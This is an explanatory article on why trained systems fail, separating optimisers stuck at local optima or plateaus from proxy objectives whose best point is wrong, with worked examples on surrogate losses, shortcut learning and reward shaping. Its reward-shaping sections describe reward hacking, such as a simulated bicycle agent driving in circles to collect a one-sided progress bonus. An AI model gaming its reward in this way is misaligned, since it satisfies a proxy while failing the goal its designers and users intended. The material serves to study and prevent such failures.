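# Local traps in reward and loss landscapes when the training objective differs from the true goal

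## What is the difference between being stuck and having the wrong objective?

Training a machine-learning system means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve a score. The score is seldom exactly what the designer wants. A speech recogniser should transcribe whatever people say to it, but training can only reduce its errors on a set of recordings. Training a helicopter autopilot to land safely can only raise the value of a formula that somebody wrote to describe a good landing. The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it during training. The proxy objective is the score that training improves instead, called a loss if training minimises it and a reward if training maximises it.

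When a trained system performs badly, training may have got stuck at a poor proxy score when better scores were possible, or it may have successfully optimised a proxy that favours bad behaviour. A graph of the score over time can look the same in both cases, because the curve levels off and stays flat. The two problems need different fixes, and a fix for one can make the other worse.

### Landscapes and gradient descent

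Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Each training step therefore moves the parameters a short way against it:

θ(next) = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the full set of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. For a reward, which is maximized, the minus sign becomes a plus. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the steps are noisy.

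The landscape is the value of an objective as a function of the parameters. With two parameters, it can be drawn as hilly ground with the loss as the height. The same vocabulary is used with a billion parameters, although the landscape can no longer be drawn. A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. *Local to Global* (Makkuva, Bondaschi et al., 2024) gives the usual definitions of the types of critical point. A local minimum is a point where the loss is no higher than anywhere else in some surrounding neighbourhood, and a global minimum is one where this holds across the whole landscape. A saddle point has points of both lower and higher loss in every neighbourhood around it, however small, like the top of a mountain pass. "Optimum" covers both minima of a loss and maxima of a reward. The basin of attraction of an optimum is the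 set of starting points from which gradient training ends there.

The same paper analyzes a small case in which the starting point determines the outcome of training. The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design used in language models, and it predicts the next symbol in a string of 0s and 1s. Each symbol depends only on the one before: a 0 switches to a 1 with probability p, and a 1 to a 0 with probability q. Makkuva and colleagues simplify the network to two parameters, an embedding e and a weight w, and find every critical point. At the global minima, the network has learned the switching rule. There are also local minima along the line e = 0, where the network ignores the current symbol and predicts only how common each symbol is overall. If p = q = 0.9, the string nearly always alternates, and a network that has learned the switching rule has a loss of about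 0.47 bits per symbol. A network on the line e = 0 gives each symbol a probability of one half, so its loss is 1 bit per symbol.

Whether training falls into the bad minimum depends on the data. Parameters usually start at random values close to zero. When p + q is above 1, the points on the line e = 0 near the origin are local minima, so training starts right beside them. When p + q is below 1, those points are local maxima, so descent moves away from them, and the bad minima lie further out.

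Researchers have long disputed how often full-sized networks encounter such minima. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*, a 2015 theoretical paper, cites a 1996 result that even a single neuron can have exponentially many local minima, but argues that larger networks tend to have friendlier landscapes because more dimensions offer more ways down. In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) measured the loss along the straight line from the starting point to the final point of several successful networks of the time, and found no significant obstacles. That is good evidence against the old fear of local minima in networks that train well, but it doesn't cover networks that train badly or show whether a low loss was the right objective.

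### Policies and expected reward

In reinforcement learning there are no right answers to copy. The system acts, and a reward tells it how well the action went. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses, usually a probability distribution over the possible actions. For a single choice, the expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ π(a) r(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the policy with parameters θ gives to action a, and r(a) is that action's reward. A policy gradient method changes θ in the direction that raises J. So J has a landscape over θ just as a loss does, with optima, saddles and basins.

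In reinforcement learning, the policy gathers its own data, so it may rarely try a better action. If it picks action A, worth 1, 999 times in 1,000 and action B, worth 10, the rest of the time, its expected reward is 1.009. Always picking B would earn 10, but a hundred trials will miss B about nine times in ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes this as the dilemma of exploitation (taking the action that now seems best) against exploration (trying actions of uncertain value). An agent that only exploits can stay with a mediocre action indefinitely. The simplest remedy is to choose actions at random a fixed fraction of the time, but this does not always work. In *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent learning to adjust another algorithm's settings stayed in poor policies under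 its original reward even when 20 to 50 per cent of its choices were random. The paper conjectures that the agent never discovered the more rewarding actions.

### Three failures

From here on, a trap is a region where performance on the true objective is poor and which gradient training does not leave in the time available. Training can end in a trap for three reasons.

The proxy may have a spurious local optimum, a point better than all its neighbours but not the proxy's best point. The transformer that predicts fifty-fifty is at such a point.

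Or the ground may be flat. A plateau is a region where the gradient is so small that training almost stops, and it needs no local optimum at all. Take the loss 1 − exp(−(x − 2)²). It has a single minimum, at x = 2, and the slope points towards it from everywhere. But at x = −4 the slope is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, and with a learning rate of 0.1 descent would need some 300 trillion steps to get clear. Nothing blocks the way, and the run is as stuck as it would be in a pit. (Policies can produce plateaus of their own, for reasons that belong with policy gradients.)

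The last possibility is a wrong global optimum, where the proxy's best point scores badly on the true objective. A search that reaches this point has not failed. In reinforcement learning, behaviour that earns high proxy reward but does poorly on the true objective is called reward hacking.

More or better search is the natural remedy when training is stuck at a local optimum or on a plateau. It doesn't help when the objective's global optimum is the wrong solution, and it can make the outcome worse if a local optimum was keeping training away from that solution.

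### One landscape and its mirror image

A single parameter is enough to show this. Let the true loss be (x − 2)², so that the designer wants x = 2. Let training minimise the proxy

(x² − 4)²/16 − hx

instead. Without the last term the proxy has two equally deep valleys, at −2 and 2. The term −hx tilts the ground, so that one valley becomes deeper.

With h = 0.3, the proxy has a minimum near −1.83 and a lower one near 2.14, separated by a barrier near −0.31. At x = −1 the slope of the proxy is 0.45, so descent moves left, away from the lower minimum, and settles at −1.83. Every start to the left of the barrier ends there. With h = −0.3, the lower minimum is near −2.14 and the higher one is near 1.83, where descent from x = 1 settles.

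| Tilt | Position | Proxy | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.3 | start, x = −1 | 0.86 | 9 |
| h = 0.3 | end of descent, x = −1.83 | 0.58 | 14.7 |
| h = 0.3 | after escape, x = 2.14 | −0.62 | 0.02 |
| h = −0.3 | start, x = 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| h = −0.3 | end of descent, x = 1.83 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| h = −0.3 | after escape, x = −2.14 | −0.62 | 17.1 |

Suppose a better optimiser can cross the barrier. With h = 0.3, crossing it cuts the true loss from 14.7 to about 0.02, but with h = −0.3, it replaces a nearly perfect solution with a bad one. The proxy column is identical in the two halves of the table, as are the slopes, the barrier and the whole training curve, so one cannot distinguish the helpful escape from the harmful one without some knowledge of the true objective.

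### Starting from a good solution

The easiest way to bring in that knowledge is to score a known better answer on the proxy. Andrew Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this the Optimization Verification test. Suppose a speech recogniser is given a recording of "I love machine learning" and outputs "I love robots". If its scoring function rates the correct sentence higher, the search missed it; otherwise, the scoring function is at fault. Ng recommends counting how many errors have each cause. If 95 per cent come from the scoring function, perfecting the search can fix only about 5 per cent.

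The test also works on whole models. In his Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng imagines a spam filter that wrongly blocks 2 per cent of legitimate mail, and a rival, trained by another method, that blocks 0.01 per cent. The test is to score the rival's parameters on the first filter's objective. If they score better than the first filter's own parameters, the optimiser fell short. Otherwise, the objective is wrong.

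A more thorough test starts training from the good solution. If training stays there, while ordinary runs end elsewhere with a worse proxy score, the ordinary runs are getting stuck. If training moves to a solution with a better proxy score but a worse true result, the objective is wrong. Researchers have observed both outcomes.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, found the objective at fault. They took small networks that solve toy language tasks perfectly, such as producing some number of a's followed by exactly as many b's, and trained them further by gradient descent. They tested three tasks, each with no penalty on the weights and with two standard penalties on their size. In every run the network moved away from the perfect weights and its loss on test strings rose. Without a penalty, the training loss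 fell slightly while the test loss rose, which indicates a wrong objective rather than a stuck optimiser. The effects are small, and each result comes from one random seed. On a task of matching brackets, the test loss went from 0.8 per cent above the theoretical optimum to 5 per cent at worst. In five of the six penalised runs the fit to the training data also worsened, presumably because the penalty had more influence on the weights than the data did.

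An earlier paper from the same group, *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024), has a starker comparison on the a's and b's, between a hand-built network that is correct for strings of any length and the best of 3,360 training configurations. The trained network failed from 73 a's onwards and reached 77.3 per cent accuracy on the test. Its training loss, before any penalty, was 0.358, the same as the hand-built network's to three digits. Another run, without early stopping (halting when results on held-out data stop improving), lowered the loss to 0.357 but had an accuracy of 65 per cent.

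Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion in an experiment designed to separate the two faults. Their proxy is description length, which is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to write down the answers given the network. The task is parity, deciding whether a string holds an odd or an even number of 1s. Training from hand-set weights produced a network with a description length of about 870 bits that classifies every test string correctly, including strings longer than any in training. Training from random weights on the same objective produced a network with a description length of 2.8 million bits that classifies only 60.4 per cent of the longer strings correctly. The objective scores the first network far better, but the optimiser did not find it from random weights.

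Training that stays near a good starting point is only weak evidence that the objective is sound. In the example above with h = −0.3, training that starts at x = 2 moves to 1.83 and stops, still with a tiny true loss. But a run from x = −1 ends at −2.14 with a better proxy score and a true loss of 17.1, so the comparison with ordinary runs is necessary. A run may also stay only because its steps are too small. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (2026), a network that modelled an industrial process began at weights that reproduced the process's true peak, and training on a different set of measurements pulled it away. A smaller learning rate reduced the drift, but the paper notes that this only preserved an optimum the experimenters had supplied. Too large a step can also throw training out of a good optimum, so a run that leaves and ends with a worse proxy score points to the optimiser's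 settings, not the objective.

All of this requires a good solution to start from, but Ng's comparison needs only an answer better than the system's own. A human pilot's landing, for example, can be scored with the reward formula even if nobody believes it is the best landing possible. However, it cannot serve as a starting point for training unless someone first finds parameters that reproduce it. When no better answer is available, repeated runs can show that the search is imperfect if some reach a higher proxy score than others, but they cannot show whether the highest score is worth reaching. Even if a good solution passes every check, this settles only how it compares with the solutions somebody has found. Lan and colleagues concede that a network nobody has examined might score better on their own preferred objective and perform worse.

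## Why can a low training loss, or even a convex one, give the wrong solution?

In classification, the proxy and the true objective differ by design, even though every training example comes with a correct answer. Take a classifier that computes a number f(x) from an input x and answers +1 or −1 according to its sign. If y is the correct label, the answer is right when the margin z = y f(x) is positive. The designer wants few mistakes, but the number of mistakes is useless as a loss for gradient descent because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It stays constant under small changes to the parameters, except for a jump when an example's margin changes sign.

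Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, a function φ of the margin z that has a usable slope. Two common choices are the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)). Both are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never runs below the graph. If f is linear in the parameters, the total loss is also convex and has no spurious local optimum.

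Under one assumption, minimising the surrogate also minimises the mistakes. Suppose that a fraction p of the cases with input x have the label +1. The average loss at x is then

R(f) = p φ(f) + (1 − p) φ(−f)

and the best answer is +1 if p is above one half. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if, for every p other than one half, outputs with the wrong sign cannot bring R arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value. For a convex φ it is enough that φ slopes downwards at zero. The slope of R at f = 0 is (2p − 1) φ′(0), which is negative when p is above one half, so R falls as f becomes positive, and because R is convex its low point must be on that side. The logistic loss, for instance, is lowest at f = log(p/(1 − p)), which is positive exactly when p exceeds one half.

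Calibration assumes that f can take its best value at each x separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all inputs, so changing the output for one input changes it for others. Calibration therefore guarantees few mistakes only if the class of models can come close to the best output for all inputs at once.

### Ten points and one parameter

A very small example is enough to break the guarantee. Nine points have x = 1 and label +1, one point has x = 20 and label −1, and the classifier is sign(wx). Any w above 0 gets nine of the ten right. The total hinge loss is

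L(w) = 9 max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 + 20w)

Between w = −0.05 and w = 1 the loss equals 10 + 11w, so descent lowers w. Below −0.05 the distant point contributes nothing and the loss is 9 − 9w, which rises as w falls. The minimum is therefore at w = −0.05, where the classifier gets nine of the ten points wrong. A run that starts at w = 1 reaches this minimum without being trapped in a local one, and its loss falls from 21 to 9.45 while its mistakes rise from one to nine.

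No other calibrated convex loss does better on these points. The slope of the total loss at w = 0 is 9φ′(0) − 20φ′(0) = −11φ′(0), which is positive whenever φ′(0) is negative, so the minimum falls at a negative w. A convex loss of this kind must grow at least in proportion to the size of a mistake, so one distant point can outweigh nine near ones.

There are two ways out. One is a richer model. With an added constant, f = wx + b, the values w = −2/19 and b = 21/19 give all ten points a margin of exactly 1, so the hinge loss is zero and there are no mistakes. The other is a loss that stops growing, such as the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^z), which never exceeds 1 however bad the mistake. Its total approaches its lowest value, 1, as w grows, and there nine points are right. But the sigmoid loss is not convex, and the total also has a local minimum near w = −0.096, with a loss of 4.84, behind a barrier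 near w = 0.096. Descent from w = 0 ends in it with nine mistakes. So the convex loss has no trap but the wrong optimum, and the bounded loss moves the optimum to the right side at the price of a trap. (Designers of misfits for seismic imaging also seek convexity, with the same proviso that it says nothing about where the minimum is.)

*Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this. A halfspace is a classifier that labels a point according to which side of a plane through the origin it lies on, and an adversary may flip some of the labels. In the proof, the inputs follow a normal distribution and the adversary flips labels only among points far from the origin, much like the point at x = 20. If the best halfspace has error rate opt, minimising any convex surrogate gives an error rate of at least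 the order of opt × √log(1/opt). The same flipped labels give this result for every convex surrogate, and more data would not help, because the theorem concerns the exact average over the distribution. The near-best halfspaces all lie within a narrow cone of directions, and every convex surrogate has a non-zero gradient throughout that cone, so it cannot have a minimum there.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does better on a sigmoid loss. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that it reaches an error rate within a constant factor of opt, plus a margin that shrinks with more data. They fix the length of the weight vector and prove that the gradient is then small only near the best direction or its exact opposite, and counting mistakes distinguishes the two. If the sigmoid is too steep, the loss depends almost entirely on points close to the plane, and the adversary may have corrupted all of those.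 A suitable steepness depends on opt, which isn't known beforehand, so the algorithm tries a range of values and keeps the candidate with the fewest mistakes.

The gap is small for normally distributed inputs. The factor √log(1/opt) is about 2.1 when opt is 1 per cent and 3.7 when it is one in a million, though the theorem does not specify the constants. The gap is larger for distributions with more extreme values. In one such family, the bound for convex losses is of the order of opt^(2/3), which is 4.6 per cent when opt is 1 per cent.

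### Do neural networks have bad minima?

A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters even if φ is convex, so spurious local optima are possible again. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) proved that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of the squared loss is global for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by weights and add. Deeper linear networks do have saddle points where the curvature gives no direction of descent, so training may still slow down there. Kawaguchi extended the result to networks with ReLU neurons, which output max(0, w·x), but only by assuming that which neurons are active does not depend on the input. In a real network it does, and Kawaguchi lists the assumption as unrealistic.

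Without that assumption, the result fails even for small networks. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. Each network sums the outputs of its ReLU neurons. The inputs follow a normal distribution and the loss is the exact average over it, so a shortage of data cannot cause the spurious minima. A student with as many neurons as the teacher can reach a loss of zero. The table shows the share of 1,000 runs from random starts that ended in a spurious local minimum.

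| Neurons in teacher | Student of equal size | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

A computer-assisted proof confirmed that these end points lie next to true local minima. In the smallest example, one student neuron points roughly opposite to the teacher neuron it should match, and the other five have shifted a little to compensate. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, show that this is the general pattern. The minima fall into families by the number of reversed student neurons. The correctly aligned neurons compensate for the reversed ones until the gradient is zero, so gradient descent no longer turns the reversed neurons round. In their 10,000 simulated runs with 17 teacher neurons, the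 final losses clustered at the few values the theory predicts.

*Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding one or two extra neurons turns certain symmetric minima into saddle points. But Huang and colleagues find that families with more reversed neurons can survive the added width. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a teacher with two inputs and three neurons for which a spurious minimum exists at every student width of three or more. Adding a skip connection, a direct linear path from the inputs to the output with trainable weights, removes this minimum. A ReLU is the sum of a symmetric part, |z|/2, and a linear part, z/2. The skip connection takes over the linear part, so the neurons only have to match the symmetric part. Their theorem on skip connections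 applies only when the teacher neurons' directions lie in one plane, and it excludes only minima where the student's output weights are not negative. The group used AI systems to find the proofs and checked them with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. The theorem does not show how often training would end in the surviving minima.

Averaging the loss over a finite data set can add local minima. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues, 2017) shows that even when a straight line separates the two classes, a two-layer ReLU network has a local minimum with a hinge loss above one half. At that point, at least half of the examples activate no neuron, so they contribute no gradient. The loss is flat around this minimum, so it is also a plateau. More data may not remove such minima. *Benign population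 landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) analyses a nonsmooth problem in which the expected loss has no spurious minima, but the loss on a random sample has one with probability above 0.136, however large the sample.

All of these networks are tiny by current standards, and the theory does not predict how often large ones get stuck. In the student and teacher experiments, at least, a stuck run is easy to recognise because its loss stays above zero, which is known to be achievable.

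### Perfect on the training set

A network can also reach the lowest possible training error and still perform poorly on new data. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, deliberately steered SGD to such solutions. They first trained image classifiers on real images with random labels until the networks had memorised the labels, then trained them on the true labels. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the true labels starting from random weights. The table shows accuracy on new images for one network, ResNet18, on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Training accuracy was 100 per cent, or within 0.01 percentage points of it, in every case.

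| Training method | From random weights | After random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and the penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Data augmentation means also training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the pictures, and momentum means that each step carries over part of the previous ones. Plain SGD reached a perfect training score from both starting points, but the resulting networks differed by almost 29 points on new images. On CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes, the loss of accuracy reached 40 per cent. Because the good and bad networks had the same training score, minimising it did not push SGD out of the region it started in. Relative to the size of the weights, SGD moved about 0.2 from the memorised solution to fit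 the true labels, against 0.95 from a random start.

Liu and colleagues credit the recovery to explicit regularisation, such as augmentation and a weight penalty, which favours simpler models. This changes the proxy so that the memorised solution no longer scores as well as the good one. But momentum, which changes only the optimiser, almost completely closes the gap by itself. With their setting of 0.9, it makes steps in a steady direction about ten times as long, and they acknowledge that very large steps might also move plain SGD away from the memorised solution. So on this network, the evidence supports a larger role for the optimiser than they give it. The starting point is also artificial, since nobody trains on random labels first in practice. From random weights, plain SGD gave nearly the same accuracy each time.

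### Shortcuts and gradient starvation

Ordinary data can lead to a similar result without sabotage. Suppose every training photograph of a cow has grass in it and no other photograph does. A model that detects grass then makes no training mistakes, but fails on a cow on a beach. The grass is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the one the designer intended. Detecting grass and detecting cows give the same answers on every training example, so the training loss cannot distinguish them, and gradient descent favours whichever feature lowers the loss faster.

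A model with two weights shows how strong this effect can be. Let the intended feature equal y, and let the shortcut, a stronger signal, equal 5y. The model's output is a times the intended feature plus b times the shortcut, so every training example has the margin m = a + 5b. Under the logistic loss, gradient descent raises a at a rate proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), and b five times as fast. If both weights start at zero, b is always five times a. When the margin reaches 5, a is only 0.19, and the factor 1/(1 + e^m) has dropped from 0.5 to 0.0067. Without the shortcut, the factor at a = 0.19 would still be 0.45, nearly seventy times as large.

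This is gradient starvation. The model learns the shortcut faster, which makes its training answers confident and removes the error signal it needs to learn the intended feature. If the shortcut is missing in later use, the margin falls from 5 to 0.19, and a little noise can make the answer wrong. If the shortcut's relation to the label reverses, the margin becomes a − 5b, which is negative, so every answer is wrong.

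If the shortcut points the wrong way in one training example out of twenty, only the intended feature can classify every example correctly. The proxy's best solution is then the one the designer wants, and gradient descent eventually reaches it. But the model learns the shortcut first, after which the gradient for the intended feature falls to about a fifth of its starting value. With a learning rate of 0.1, these exceptions stay misclassified for more than 200 steps, so a run that stops early keeps the shortcut. Without the shortcut, a single step would have classified every example correctly. It is harder to say how much of this carries over to deep networks, where the ease of learning a feature can't be read off the data.

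### When descent on one function bounds another

Sometimes one can prove that training on a proxy does lower something else. Frei and Gu (2021), in *Proxy Convexity*, give a condition for this. A function f is (g, h)-proxy convex if there are functions g and h such that, for all parameter vectors w and v,

⟨∇f(w), w − v⟩ ≥ g(w) − h(v)

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. An ordinary convex function satisfies this with g and h both equal to f. (Frei and Gu call g the proxy. In the terms used here the proxy objective is f, and g is what one would like to bound.)

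The proof follows the distance from the current parameters to some fixed comparison point v. One step of gradient descent changes the squared distance as follows:

‖w(next) − v‖² = ‖w − v‖² − 2η⟨∇f(w), w − v⟩ + η²‖∇f(w)‖²

If the gradient is never longer than L, the condition implies that the squared distance falls by at least 2η(g(w) − h(v)) − η²L². So whenever g(w) is larger than h(v) + ηL²/2, the step brings w closer to v. That cannot go on for ever, because a squared distance cannot drop below zero. Adding up T steps from the start w₀ gives

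lowest g reached ≤ h(v) + ηL²/2 + ‖w₀ − v‖²/(2ηT)

A small enough learning rate and enough steps make the last two terms arbitrarily small. The bound is on g, although training used only the gradient of f, and it holds even if f has local minima. It applies to the best point reached during training, which may not be the last.

For example, the squared loss of a single ReLU neuron is not convex, and gradient descent cannot in general reach its lowest possible value, F*. Frei and Gu show that, with suitable g and h and some assumptions about the inputs, gradient descent reaches a loss of the order of √F*. This guarantee is good only if F* is small. If F* is 0.0001, it is of the order of 0.01.

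For classification they use a related condition, under which a small gradient of f forces g to be small. Here g is the steepness of the logistic loss, 1/(1 + e^z), averaged over the examples. This is the same sigmoid loss that worked on halfspaces. Every misclassified example has a steepness of at least one half, so the error rate is at most 2g. If training reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, g is therefore small and few examples are misclassified.

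The implication holds only if some direction in parameter space improves the margin of nearly every example, so that their contributions to the gradient do not cancel. The ten-point dataset has no such direction. Raising w by one unit adds 1 to the margin of each of the nine near points and subtracts 20 from the margin of the distant one. At the minimum of the logistic loss, the points' contributions to the gradient cancel, so the gradient is zero even though nine of the ten answers are wrong.

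## How do hints added to a reward create false optima?

In reinforcement learning, a designer can often state success exactly: the robot reached the goal or it did not. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, write such a reward as

r = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, otherwise 0

Here s is the state in which an episode (one attempt at the task) ends, g is the goal, d measures the distance between them, and δ is the distance within which the agent counts as having arrived. A sparse reward is zero for everything short of success. It stays close to the true objective, but it is hard to learn from. Suppose the agent must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row. An untrained agent that picks at random succeeds about once in a million episodes, and every other episode returns 0 whatever the agent did. The expected reward slopes towards the goal, but too gently to detect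 in training, so the agent starts on a plateau.

Designers add intermediate rewards to guide the agent, a practice called reward shaping. Distance to the goal is an obvious hint, since the test for success already uses it.

### The right best point, and a trap on the way

Trott and colleagues examine a shaped reward that is 1 at the goal, as before, and −d(s, g) everywhere else. Every state outside the goal now scores below zero, so the goal still has the highest reward. But the agent may have to move away from the goal before it can reach it, which lowers its reward.

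Suppose an agent stands at a wall with the goal 2 metres away on the other side, reachable only by a long route. Reaching the goal earns 1, and the hint penalises any other outcome by the agent's final distance from the goal in metres. Staying put then earns −2, while getting lost on the way might leave the agent 5 metres from the goal and earn −5. If a fraction q of trips succeed, setting off earns q − 5(1 − q) = 6q − 5 on average, which beats −2 only when q is above one half. Below that, the policy gradient makes setting off less likely, strongly so when q is small, and the agent gets less practice at the route. Under the sparse reward alone, setting off earns q on average and staying earns 0, so the gradient always favours setting off, though only weakly when q is small.

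Trott and colleagues demonstrate a false optimum on a warped circular track. The agent sees its position, moves five times, and gets a reward based on where it ends up. From its starting place, moving closer to the goal leads to a spot where the straight-line distance to the goal is at a local minimum. Training with a reward based on that distance concentrates the agent's end points there.

The same trap can arise when the agent never has to move away from the goal. In another of their tasks, the agent travels over a 13 × 13 grid of blank pixels and switches pixels on or off to copy a picture. The distance to the goal is the number of wrong pixels. If the picture has 20 lit pixels, switching a random pixel on the blank grid corrects it 20 times in 169 and otherwise makes it wrong. Early in training, switching therefore lowers the reward on average, and the agent learns not to switch anything.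 Agents trained this way never made progress. In a similar building task in Minecraft, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

### Sibling Rivalry

If the designer knows where the trap is, a reward for keeping away from it is enough. Trott and colleagues call the place to avoid an anti-goal, ḡ, and change the reward to

r′ = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, otherwise min(0, d(s, ḡ) − d(s, g))

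The agent quickly learns to reach the goal on the warped track when the anti-goal is placed at the known local optimum. In most tasks the local optima are unknown, so the paper's method, Sibling Rivalry, estimates them from the agent's behaviour. It runs two episodes with the same policy, start and goal, and uses the end point of each as the anti-goal for the other.

In the example with the wall, two siblings that both stay put get −2 each, because the distance between them is zero. If one wanders off and ends 5 metres from the goal and 4 metres from its sibling, it gets −1 instead of −5, so wandering now scores higher than staying.

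The sibling that ended at the wall is also rewarded for the distance between them, so training on it would pull the policy back toward the wall. Sibling Rivalry therefore always trains on the episode that ended farther from the goal, and trains on the closer one only if it reached the goal or the two ended within a chosen distance ε of each other. As the agent learns the task, more episodes receive a reward of 1, and the reward returns to the original sparse one.

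The main tests compared four methods. Two of them trained an agent on the distance reward using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, with and without Sibling Rivalry. The other two learned from the sparse reward. One was a curiosity method, which adds a bonus for events that a learned model fails to predict. The other was hindsight replay, which relabels a failed episode as a success at reaching wherever it ended. In the point maze, the agent sees its own coordinates and the goal's, but not the walls. In the ant maze, a simulated walking robot has to get round a U-shaped bend. The maze columns show how many of five runs found the goal.

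| Method | Point maze | Ant maze | Copying pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, distance reward | 0 | 0 | no progress |
| PPO with Sibling Rivalry | 5 | 5 | learns the task |
| Curiosity | 1 | 2 | fails |
| Hindsight replay | 1 | 3 | learns quickly |

In the point maze, PPO with the distance reward always ended up in the same corridor at the top. In the ant maze, the three runs of hindsight replay that found the goal never reached it reliably. Five runs per method is a small sample, but zero out of five against five out of five is a clear difference, and the same reversal appears in all three tasks. Sibling Rivalry also solved the Minecraft task, on which Trott and colleagues did not test the sparse-reward methods.

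The method requires a goal that can be expressed as a state, a distance function, and whole episodes between updates. It also requires control over each episode's goal and, in its standard form, its start, although the maze agent learned even faster when sibling episodes started from different places. The threshold ε needs tuning. In the point maze, a low ε discarded so many of the episodes that ended closer to the goal that the agent progressed slowly, and a high ε left it stuck in the top corridor again. Fewer values of ε worked in U-shaped mazes with longer arms, and at the longest setting nearly every point on the way to the goal scored worse than the trap.

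### Rewards that pay for going in circles

The distance reward creates a spurious local optimum without changing the best policy, but other hints create a wrong global optimum. In a well-known case, an agent on a simulated bicycle was rewarded for driving towards the goal and not penalised for driving away. It drove in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (designers' account, quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

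Klassen reproduces the fault with four states in a row. Each move between them has a reward of −1, and a final step from the last state reaches the goal and earns 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for each move forward. The alternative in the right-hand column also subtracts 3 for each move back.

| Move | Task reward | With 3 for moving forward | With 3 also taken away for moving back |
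|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Both together | −2 | 1 | −2 |

With the one-sided bonus, an agent earns 1 for each trip forward and back. It earns 106 in total by taking the direct route, so it earns more by shuttling back and forth for long enough. The two-sided bonus cancels over each round trip, leaving only the penalty for the two moves.

Hints written by language models can have the same fault. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step can favour long episodes or a delayed finish. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate this way, but it can still change which course of action scores best.

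### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised the two-sided bonus. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward received after t steps by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising each state is, and adds the following bonus to every move from s to s′:

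F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, which leaves the entire ranking of policies unchanged.

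A single step of a loop can still earn a positive bonus, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that looping cannot raise the discounted total. The theorem's converse is that no other form of bonus, apart from a rescaling of the reward, is guaranteed to preserve the best policies when the designer knows nothing about how the environment works or what it rewards.

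*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that the potential of the final state must be zero. If Φ(s) = −d(s, g), γ = 1 and the final potential is not set to zero, the bonuses add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. Apart from a constant, this is the same distance reward that held the agent at the wall, so the trap comes entirely from the final state's potential.

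### What the theorem does not promise

Setting that final potential to zero removes the trap, but with exact gradients it also removes the hint's effect on training. If the expected return of every policy drops by the same constant, the slopes of the landscape don't change, so training would follow the same path as it would without the bonus. Potential-based shaping therefore adds no false optimum, but it also leaves the plateau flat.

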